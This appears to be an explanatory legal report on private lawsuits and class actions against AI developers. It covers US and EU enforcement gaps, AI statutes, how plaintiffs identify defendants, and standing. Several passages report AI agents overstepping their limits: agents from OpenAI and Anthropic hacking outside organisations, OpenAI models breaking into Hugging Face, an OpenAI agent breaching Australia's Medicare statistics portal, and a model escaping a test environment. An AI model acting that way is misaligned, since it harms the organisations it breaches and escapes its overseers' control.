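# Private lawsuits and class actions as a means of enforcing the law against AI developers

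## What regulators lack, and who else may sue

Private enforcement means using lawsuits by private parties, rather than action by a government body, to make companies obey the law. American antitrust, securities, civil rights and consumer law have relied on it for decades. In the last few years, people have also used it against AI developers, the companies that train AI models or build AI products, and deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use those products on customers, job applicants, patients and others. It is an open question whether such suits can enforce the law where regulators lack the powers, staff or will to do so. Most of the evidence is American, because American procedure gives private plaintiffs unusually strong tools.

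In 2024, a family sued the developer of an AI companion, a chatbot that can keep up a relationship with its user over many conversations, after their 14-year-old formed an intense relationship with it and later died. They alleged that the relationship had led to suicidal behaviour. No official could have brought that case under a chatbot law. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a law firm's review of American AI regulation, lists eight state statutes on AI companions, and the earliest took effect in November 2025, after the family sued. The family relied on ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and the case reached the evidence-gathering stage before the two sides settled in January 2026.

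### Where public enforcement falls short

A regulator can fail such a family for four reasons. It may have no legal power over the conduct. It may have the power but too few people who understand the systems. It may never hear of the harm. Or it may know enough to act and be able to, but decide not to.

Federal agencies in the United States have no general AI statute to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applies its older authority over unfair and deceptive practices to AI companies. But its recent cases concern misleading claims, according to Alston & Bird, and a chatbot can injure someone even when its developer has made no such claims.

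Most AI-specific rules therefore come from the states, where the attorney general is the usual enforcer. In Colorado, that arrangement has so far produced no enforcement. The state passed a broad AI statute in 2024 that required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act on constitutional grounds (HR Dive, 2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act would force AI systems "to incorporate discriminatory ideology" (quoted by Baker McKenzie). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's intervention as the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025.

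Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case because the legislature looked likely to rewrite the act. A magistrate judge agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that, under the order, companies can't be penalized or investigated for anything they do up to the fourteenth day after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. At that point xAI had not yet filed the request.

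Colorado legislators introduced the rewrite on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the rewrite removed the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Most of the remaining duties concern disclosure. From 1 January 2027 deployers must tell people that they use an automated decision-making system and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can also ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. The attorney general alone may enforce these duties, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

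Even that may have to wait. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June that the court's order also covers the new act, and that xAI's motion is due within 28 days of the state's final rules. In October those rules were still an interim draft. If they become final at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file. The attorney general cannot penalise a company for anything it does up to two weeks after the judge rules. On that reading, a Coloradan turned down for a flat by an algorithm in January 2027 will have new statutory rights but nobody able to enforce them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the 2024 act never took effect.

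The European Union has more formal power. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

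Within weeks the Commission faced a harder test, when it began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said the act gave it the powers it needed, including, in extreme cases, the power to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the remark and calls a recall the act's strongest measure. By October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was reporting doubts about whether the act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

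Staffing is another problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European unit evaluating models had 36 people as the new powers took effect. The national authorities that will police high-risk systems are further behind. Each member state had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

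Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) lists 307 enforcement activities by US state attorneys general and privacy regulators between 2020 and April 2026, across privacy, data security and AI. Thirty-six concerned AI, including nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. This is fast growth from almost nothing, but the totals overstate it because the law firm counts published guidance and announced priorities alongside lawsuits. Of the 43 activities in all three fields in early 2026, only 27 had a named defendant. Three of the 36 AI entries dealt with automated decision-making and three with model safety. New York has tried to address the staffing problem through the RAISE Act, its law on the most advanced models. The act creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services and charges developers for it, according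 to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

Regulators also depend on others to tell them what has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the AI Act's rapporteur in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office now runs separate channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on someone else's model.

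American reporting duties mostly concern catastrophes. The frontier-model laws of California and New York, which cover the most powerful models, put their main obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Alston & Bird's example of a reportable event is a security failure that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither law requires anyone to report that an algorithm wrongly refused a loan.

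Political will is the hardest of the four to measure, though its direction in Washington is fairly clear. The order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" and told agencies to withhold money from states that pass them. It made exceptions for children's safety, data-centre construction and government procurement. The FTC set aside a consent decree, a binding settlement, with an AI company that it had accused of helping customers to produce fake product reviews. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a further federal proposal against state AI laws, in July 2026, singled out Colorado's act, which the state had already repealed. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* cautions that the administration still wants some rules, since it has asked Congress for a light national standard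 that would displace the state laws.

State officials differ in how they approach enforcement. Several attorneys general have sued OpenAI on behalf of their states, but Colorado's Department of Law has told companies that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust to the new act. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the department later. The Chamber wanted firmer protection for business, but the people the act is meant to protect cannot hold the department to its statement either.

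### Why let private parties enforce the law

A private right of action is a provision in a statute, or a court's reading of one, that lets an injured person sue when someone violates it. The usual argument for letting injured people enforce the law is that they tend to know a company has cheated or hurt them before any official does, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to act. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings pay for the investigation themselves, so enforcement does not stop when an agency's budget runs out. A president can redirect the FTC but cannot order a family to drop a negligence claim, because private plaintiffs need nobody's permission to sue. Courts also have to decide any case that the parties do not settle, so judges end up answering questions that legislatures have not reached, such as whether a chatbot is a product.

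Much of this applies well to AI. Employers, landlords, insurers and hospitals all use AI tools, and an agency with a few dozen specialists can examine only a handful of them. The people affected are already present wherever the tools are used.

The argument from information is weaker, because it depends on victims knowing that they are victims. AI systems are opaque, meaning that it is hard to know how they reached an output, either because the company keeps this secret or because no one can fully explain it. A job applicant who gets a form rejection cannot tell whether software ranked her last, let alone why. A statute that only officials may enforce can still help a private plaintiff here. Once deployers start sending the notices that Colorado's statute requires, people will learn that an automated system played a part in a decision against them, and those who suspect bias can use that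 knowledge to sue under older discrimination law.

Cost is the other weak point. To show what an algorithm did, a plaintiff may need expert witnesses, access to the system for testing and the ability to sustain a long dispute over trade secrets. A valid claim for $50,000 is not worth bringing alone if the experts charge $150,000. Lawyers call a claim that costs more to litigate than it can recover a negative-value claim. The United States addresses this problem through class actions, in which one named plaintiff represents everyone in a defined group and a single set of experts serves them all.

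Private and public enforcement also overlap. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* mentions that private law firms already do much of the work on some state enforcement actions.

Critics of private enforcement usually argue that lawyers choose cases by the fee they expect, not by how serious the wrong is, and that companies settle weak claims when defending them would cost more. They add that judges and juries decide one dispute at a time, after the damage, and can leave companies with inconsistent rules that no elected body chose.

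### The laws a private plaintiff can use

Most suits against AI developers rest on law much older than the technology. Negligence, the broadest basis for these suits, makes a defendant liable when its failure to take reasonable care injures someone to whom it owed a duty. In the death cases that White & Case surveys, families argue that the developer did not design its system to prevent foreseeable harm and did not warn users about it. Newer suits extend negligence claims to harm suffered by people who never used the product. In one, the family of someone who died in a mass shooting has sued a chatbot developer, alleging that the gunman used the chatbot to help plan the attack.

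Product liability goes further, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. But the court must first decide whether software is a "product" at all. New York courts used to be reluctant to treat it as one. In June 2025, in *Nazario v ByteDance*, a trial court there let strict product liability and negligence claims go forward against social media companies over the design of their algorithms. Plaintiffs in AI cases make a similar argument about chatbots that maximise engagement and foster emotional dependence, and more recently about image generators that lack safeguards against producing sexual images of real people.

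State consumer protection statutes forbid deceptive business practices, and often unfair ones, and many let consumers sue. They matter for AI partly because consumers can try to use them when a newer statute gives them no right to sue. New York, for example, requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has set a price using a customer's personal data, and authorises the attorney general to seek up to $1,000 per violation. That law gives shoppers no express right to sue, but they can argue that breaking it is a deceptive practice under the state's general consumer protection statute. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that plaintiffs have had mixed success with this kind of argument.

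A shopper who wins such a suit may not recover much. The shopper cannot collect the attorney general's penalties and must show a loss of their own, which is difficult when the violation is a missing notice. Frankfurt Kurnit draws a comparison with a California class action against the department store Kohl's over discounts from supposed former prices. In 2016 a federal court ended the restitution claims because every method of calculating what the store owed was either legally unsound or produced a figure of zero. New York has since widened its consumer statute to cover unfair and abusive practices, but only the attorney general can enforce the new provisions. An early version of the bill let consumers sue, but legislators removed that right to get the bill passed, according to DLA Piper (2026).

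Discrimination law needs less adapting. Federal and state civil rights statutes already let people sue over discrimination in employment, housing and lending, whether a manager or software made the decision. Colorado's new act leaves such suits in place and adds a rule for dividing fault between developer and deployer.

Privacy claims concern both the data that companies feed into AI systems and the data that leaks out. Alston & Bird cites a suit against Mixpanel, an analytics company that worked for a large chatbot provider, after a breach exposed names, email addresses and approximate locations. The plaintiffs dropped the suit before the court ruled. Some privacy laws provide statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation that plaintiffs can recover without proving the size of their loss. These damages matter a great deal when thousands of people have each lost something whose value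 is hard to measure.

Copyright law offers statutory damages too, and authors and other creators have used it to bring class actions over the training of AI models on their work. Developers claim fair use in their defence, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. By mid-2026 three courts had ruled on how fair use applies to AI, each with different reasoning. One judge in northern California compared training a model with teaching schoolchildren to write, but did not accept the defence for a training library that the developer had downloaded from unauthorised sources. Another judge of the same court rejected the comparison and focused instead on the risk that AI output would dilute the market for human work.

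Whichever of these claims a plaintiff brings in California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah has a similar rule for generative AI.

### AI statutes that allow private suits, and those that do not

Plaintiffs who rely on older law have to argue by analogy. Suing is simpler under a recent AI statute with its own private right of action, because the legislature has already specified what the company had to do. The clearest examples are the companion chatbot laws of Washington and Oregon, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Operators must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and must have safeguards against output that could induce suicidal thoughts. They may not use manipulative techniques on users they know to be minors, such as having the chatbot feign distress when a child tries to log off.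 Consumers in both states can sue for actual damages, according to Alston & Bird. A family in the position of the one that sued in 2024 could point to specific duties in those states' laws.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, also lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another California law, AB 621, lets victims of deepfake pornography sue.

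California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A breach can cost up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. The one exception to public enforcement is that an employee whose whistleblower rights the company violates can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This exception does not help people harmed by the model. New York's RAISE Act has no private right of action either, and Alston & Bird describes the attorney general's authority under it as exclusive.

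Legislators in both states also cut the penalties before the laws were final. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 started with a maximum penalty of $10 million. The RAISE Act's penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the share is far smaller for the leading AI companies.

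Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Someone injured by an incident therefore cannot simply ask the state for the report. They would have to sue the developer on some other ground and try to obtain the report during the case.

| Statute | Subject | Can an injured person sue under it? |
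|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | Yes |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbots | Yes |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Yes |
| California AB 621 | Deepfake pornography | Yes |
| Maine L.D. 1727 | Chatbots | Not stated; a violation is an unfair trade practice |
| New York companion law | Companion chatbots | No express right |
| New York pricing law | Personalised algorithmic pricing | No express right |
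| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | No, except whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | No |

Maine's law does not specify who may sue, but it classes a violation as an unfair trade practice. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks this practically encourages private suits under the state's general consumer law.

The fate of New York's consumer bill suggests that the table reflects political bargaining, in which sponsors can give up a private right of action to win votes. The kind of victim explains the table less well. A child using a chatbot or a woman depicted in a deepfake is easy to identify, while the frontier laws guard against disasters that might strike anyone. But an applicant whom an algorithm rejected is just as identifiable, and Colorado's law doesn't let that applicant sue.

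### The course of a civil suit

An American civil suit starts with a complaint, which names the defendant and sets out the facts and the legal claims. In an AI case, naming the defendant requires working out whose system did the harm. In federal court the plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case at the start because the complaint, even if true, does not support a claim. If the claim survives, the parties move to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. The plaintiff must then prove causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct brought about the injury, with evidence strong enough to reach a trial and then to persuade a judge or jury. Anyone suing on behalf of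 others also needs class certification, the court's decision that the case may proceed for the whole group. In a class action for damages the result binds every member who has not opted out, whereas in a collective action, a procedure for employment claims, people join only by opting in. A plaintiff who wins may get money or an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The two sides can settle at any point, as the 14-year-old's family and the developer did once their case had reached discovery.

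## Finding out which AI system caused the harm and whom to sue

The family that sued over the companion chatbot in 2024 could name the product because their child had spent months talking to it. But someone scored by an AI system in the background must first learn that AI was involved, then find out which system it was, and then decide which of the companies behind it to sue.

### Learning that an AI system was involved, and which one

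On 17 December 2025 Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal and got no interview. The web address of each application form included "eightfold.ai/careers", which an applicant could easily miss. Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among the company's customers.

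In January 2026 Kistler and another rejected applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) gives their account of how the scoring works. The software compares an applicant's CV with the job description, then adds other features, such as how far the skills overlap and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes turns all this into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. They allege that employers typically look only at the high scorers.

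The plaintiffs took most of this from Eightfold's own marketing, privacy policy, patent and engineering blog. They have not seen their own scores. They allege that Eightfold collected Kistler's location data and device activity, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts that a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet confirm.

They chose the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, because it gives people a right to see what others have compiled about them. A company that assembles or evaluates information about people for employers to use in hiring is a "consumer reporting agency". It must show people their information and its sources on request, and it must investigate alleged errors. An employer needs an applicant's permission before ordering a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. If Eightfold is such an agency, applicants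 can demand their scores without suing anyone.

They would not have to prove that the algorithm was biased either, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out. The act provides statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. A similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000.

Eightfold argues that the act does not apply because the company makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Polenberg agrees in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) and thinks legislators should settle the matter.

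Eightfold can also cite a precedent. Mintz (2015) describes a case against LinkedIn over a feature that showed employers an applicant's possible former colleagues. The judge held that these searches were not consumer reports, partly because LinkedIn's members had supplied the information themselves. Eightfold likewise maintains that its data comes from candidates and customers. But its privacy policy, as the plaintiffs quote it, also mentions data from LinkedIn and GitHub and inferences about an applicant's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes", which goes beyond republishing a CV.

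ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026) says it is unsettled whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers AI hiring products, and that the answer will probably depend on how each product works and how its maker markets it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that administers the act, said in guidance that the act covers algorithmic hiring scores, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. The judge heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the start of September.

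If Eightfold wins, applicants will depend on newer notice laws, which vary in how much employers must disclose. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. A draft rule would have made employers name the product and its developer, but the state withdrew it in June, so applicants there may learn that AI was used without learning whose it was. In Connecticut, employers whose automated tools interact directly with applicants will have to give the tool's trade name from October 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green.

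Even a national government can have trouble finding out which AI system caused a harm. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones.

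Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

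OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, so there may be no patient with a claim. Services Australia began its investigation because the company responsible wrote to it. A small clinic that received no such message might find traces of an intrusion in its server logs, but those would show a network address rather than the name of an AI developer.

### Suing a defendant without a name

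American courts let a plaintiff in the clinic's position sue "John Doe", a placeholder for a defendant it cannot yet name. The complaint describes what the defendant did. In federal court the parties normally cannot start discovery until they have met to plan it, which is impossible when one of them is unidentified, so the plaintiff asks the judge for permission to begin early. Judges commonly consider whether Doe is a real person or company that the court could have power over, what the plaintiff has already done to identify it, and whether the claim looks strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

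If the judge agrees, the plaintiff can serve a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, on someone outside the case who is likely to know who the defendant is. The clinic would start with the cloud company that owns the network address. If that company names a customer that only resells computing power, the clinic would need a second subpoena. Once it has the right name, it amends the complaint. Film and music companies have used this procedure for years to identify people who share files. A woman depicted in a deepfake could use it to trace an anonymous poster through the website and the poster's internet provider, and then ask the poster which image generator they used. Courts usually demand more evidence before unmasking an anonymous speaker, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech.

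Plaintiffs have limited time to identify the defendant. A federal plaintiff normally has 90 days to serve the complaint, and the deadline for suing keeps running in the meantime. Most federal appeals courts do not let a plaintiff replace "Doe" with a real name after that deadline, because the rule on late changes covers mistakes about identity and they do not count ignorance as a mistake. California's state courts treat the new defendant as if it had been named at the start, provided the plaintiff really did not know who it was.

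None of this helps a rejected job applicant much. She knows which employer turned her down and could sue it by name, then use discovery to learn whose software it used. But she lacks evidence that anyone broke the law, and she needs some before she can file a complaint, even against a Doe defendant.

### Choosing among the companies in the chain

Plaintiffs in hiring cases have chosen different defendants. Kistler and Bhaumik sued only the vendor. The plaintiff in *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in Michigan in 2025, sued the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case about another company's screening tools, the judge ruled that applicants can sue a software vendor as its customers' agent. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that this ruling covers what Workday's own AI does, not criteria that an employer chose. Workday can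 therefore defend itself by blaming its customers' settings.

More companies can be involved when AI causes harm in medicine. Suppose a large AI developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. A medical software firm uses it to build a tool that summarises patients' records, and a hospital buys the tool. The tool leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a summary. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient suffers brain damage.

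The doctor owes the patient the care that a competent doctor would take, which probably includes checking for allergies. She will answer that the hospital told her to use the tool and that it had been reliable for months. That defence is weaker if the tool displayed a warning to check the original record. American doctors often carry malpractice insurance of about $1 million per claim, far less than a lifetime of care can cost. Many states also cap some malpractice damages. In 2026, California limits what clinicians must pay for pain and suffering to $470,000 if the patient survives.

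The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it has its own duty to choose, test and maintain its equipment with care. It may argue that the doctor was an independent contractor, as many American hospital doctors are, or that it reasonably trusted the software firm's test results. A large hospital has substantial insurance and assets, but a public one may have partial immunity from suit. California's cap also protects hospitals, with a separate limit.

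The patient would sue the software firm for negligence and product liability, arguing that the firm sold a tool that dropped vital information, or that it failed to warn that the tool could do so. The firm will probably deny that its software is a product. It may also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the US Food and Drug Administration approved the tool through its strictest process, federal law would bar many state claims, but most AI medical devices reach the market by an easier route that gives weaker protection. Caps on malpractice damages generally do not cover software companies. However, the patient may struggle to collect damages, because a start-up may have little money and, since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use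 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

The model's developer can pay most easily but is the hardest to hold liable. The patient would argue that the developer should have tested the model for omissions in long documents and warned its business customers. The developer will reply that it sold a general tool, that its terms required a professional to check medical output, and that the software firm wrote the instructions and chose which records to feed in. Under product liability law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that caused the defect. A model that omits details from many kinds of document might meet the first test. If the model works well elsewhere and fails only with this firm's instructions, the patient would have to show that the developer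 helped design the medical tool.

Each defendant can blame the others, so the patient has good reason to sue all four. If she leaves one out, the rest can tell the jury that the absent company was at fault. In some states, a court can make any liable defendant pay the full amount, and that defendant must then recover the others' shares. Elsewhere, each pays only its own share, so if the software firm owes 60 per cent and is bankrupt, the patient may lose that 60 per cent. Contracts often cap what a vendor owes its customer, sometimes at the price of the subscription. The patient signed none of these contracts, so the caps should not limit her claim, though they can determine which company ultimately pays.

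Harm is harder to trace when it involves an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Someone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and upload it under a pseudonym. The original developer may have no record of who used the copy, and will argue that somebody else's changes caused the harm. Two New York cases about machinery show how courts might respond. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defect the customer had created. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The manufacturer knew that other customers had done the same, and the court held that it could still have a duty to warn. An AI developer that knows people routinely remove its model's safeguards is closer to the meat grinder's manufacturer,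 although a warning is of little use when the person who removed them meant to cause harm.

Plaintiffs also look beyond the supply chain for a company with money. The family in the 2024 companion-chatbot case sued Google as well as Character.AI, the start-up that made the chatbot. Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which hired them back in 2024 and licensed the start-up's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. In May 2025 the judge let the family pursue claims that Google had supplied a component and helped to integrate it, and that it had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Google joined the settlement of January 2026, so no court decided whether either allegation was true. An investor that only provides money faces much less risk, because shareholders are not normally liable for what their company does.

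### When no one can tell which company was responsible

A plaintiff who can identify every suspect but cannot show which one caused the injury ordinarily loses. Courts have made a few exceptions. The best known, called alternative liability, comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two quail hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his.

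An AI case could fit if, for example, an employer runs every application through two vendors' tools, both tools unlawfully mark down older applicants, and the employer keeps no record of which one rejected the plaintiff. Both vendors would then be in the hunters' position. The hunters' case does not fit the patient with the penicillin allergy, because both hunters had been careless and it is unclear whether all the defendants in her case were. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) would help her more. In that case, a man had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder, and the same court required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. Later courts have mostly confined that decision to similar medical cases, and a judge might well refuse to extend it to a software company whose staff were not in the room.

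Alternative liability does not work when there are too many possible defendants to bring to court. Around 200 companies made DES, a drug that American doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it, often decades later, when few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court created market share liability. A plaintiff who sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug could recover from each in proportion to its sales, unless a company proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

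Suppose three defendants sold 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the drug, and a plaintiff's losses are $1 million. They pay her $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. She bears the remaining $100,000 herself, because the court ruled in 1988 that no defendant has to cover the share of companies missing from the lawsuit. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it caused, even if it pays some people who were harmed by another company's product.

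That reasoning works only if every company's product carried the same risk, as DES did because its makers all used one formula. A California appeal court later allowed a similar claim over asbestos brake pads, whose makers used comparable amounts of the same fibre. But Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply market share liability to lead paint, because the amount of lead a child's body would absorb varied from one paint to another. New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because the manufacturers sold them in different ways and so had not all created the same risk. Courts in Illinois and Iowa rejected the theory even for DES.

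Most AI models look more like the paint or the guns. Developers train them on different data and give them different safeguards, so two chatbots may respond very differently to a suicidal teenager. Developers also change a model while keeping its name. The risk from Eightfold's software varies even among its own customers, since the company says its Match Score depends on how each employer calibrates the job.

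The best candidate for market share liability is probably a group of apps that all run the same unaltered open-weight image model without filters. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself may be unable to tell which app produced it, and all of them posed the same danger to her. She would still need to measure each app's share, perhaps by the number of images it generated, and an American court would need jurisdiction over enough of the operators. The judge would also ask why she had not used a subpoena to find the person who posted the image. An app's operator may still have logs showing who made each image, whereas the records the DES daughters needed no longer existed.

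## Showing an injury that a court will recognise

Once a plaintiff has found the right defendant, she has to show that it injured her. A family whose child has died can do this easily. It is much harder for someone who does not know that an algorithm has scored her wrongly, or who fears a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Under American law, such claims can fail at two points. In federal court, the plaintiff must first show that she has standing. Then the law behind her claim, such as negligence, may compensate only some kinds of loss.

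### When breaking the law is not an injury

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", so a plaintiff must have standing to sue. This requires a concrete injury that affects the plaintiff personally, has already happened or is about to happen, is traceable to the defendant, and can be remedied by the court. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake clearly has an injury. If she sues the image model's developer, the developer may answer that the stranger who typed the prompt caused her harm. A court could compensate her with money, but if the model is open-weight, ordering the developer to stop distributing it would not remove the copies people already have.

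A company can break a law that protects someone without causing that person a concrete injury. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a people search engine. Its profile of Thomas Robins wrongly described him as an affluent married father in his 50s with a job and a graduate degree, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Robins sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that the rejected applicants later used against Eightfold. An appeals court let him continue because he alleged that Spokeo had violated his own rights under the act.

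The Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had asked whether the injury was personal to Robins, but not whether it was concrete. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Finds Statutory Violation Does Not Confer Standing Alone* quotes the Court's example of a harmless mistake, a wrong zip code. In 2017 the appeals court decided that Robins's injury was concrete, so he could sue.

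Five years after *Spokeo*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a whole class in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert for customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the salesman refused to sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it instead.

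Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to businesses during the seven months the case covered. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files. A jury awarded every class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court reduced the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

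The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose false alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages for them. It asked whether each person's harm resembled one for which American courts have traditionally let people sue. Telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, but defamation requires someone other than the victim to receive the statement. The Court compared the alerts that never left TransUnion's files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. At the amount per person that the appeals court had allowed, the 1,853 would receive about $9.1 million in total.

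The 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion had probably sent many of their reports to businesses at other times during the 46 months for which the law let them claim. At the same rate, it would have sent reports on about four in five class members over that period. The majority called the argument serious but wanted evidence about specific class members, which the lawyers could have sought by contacting them. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

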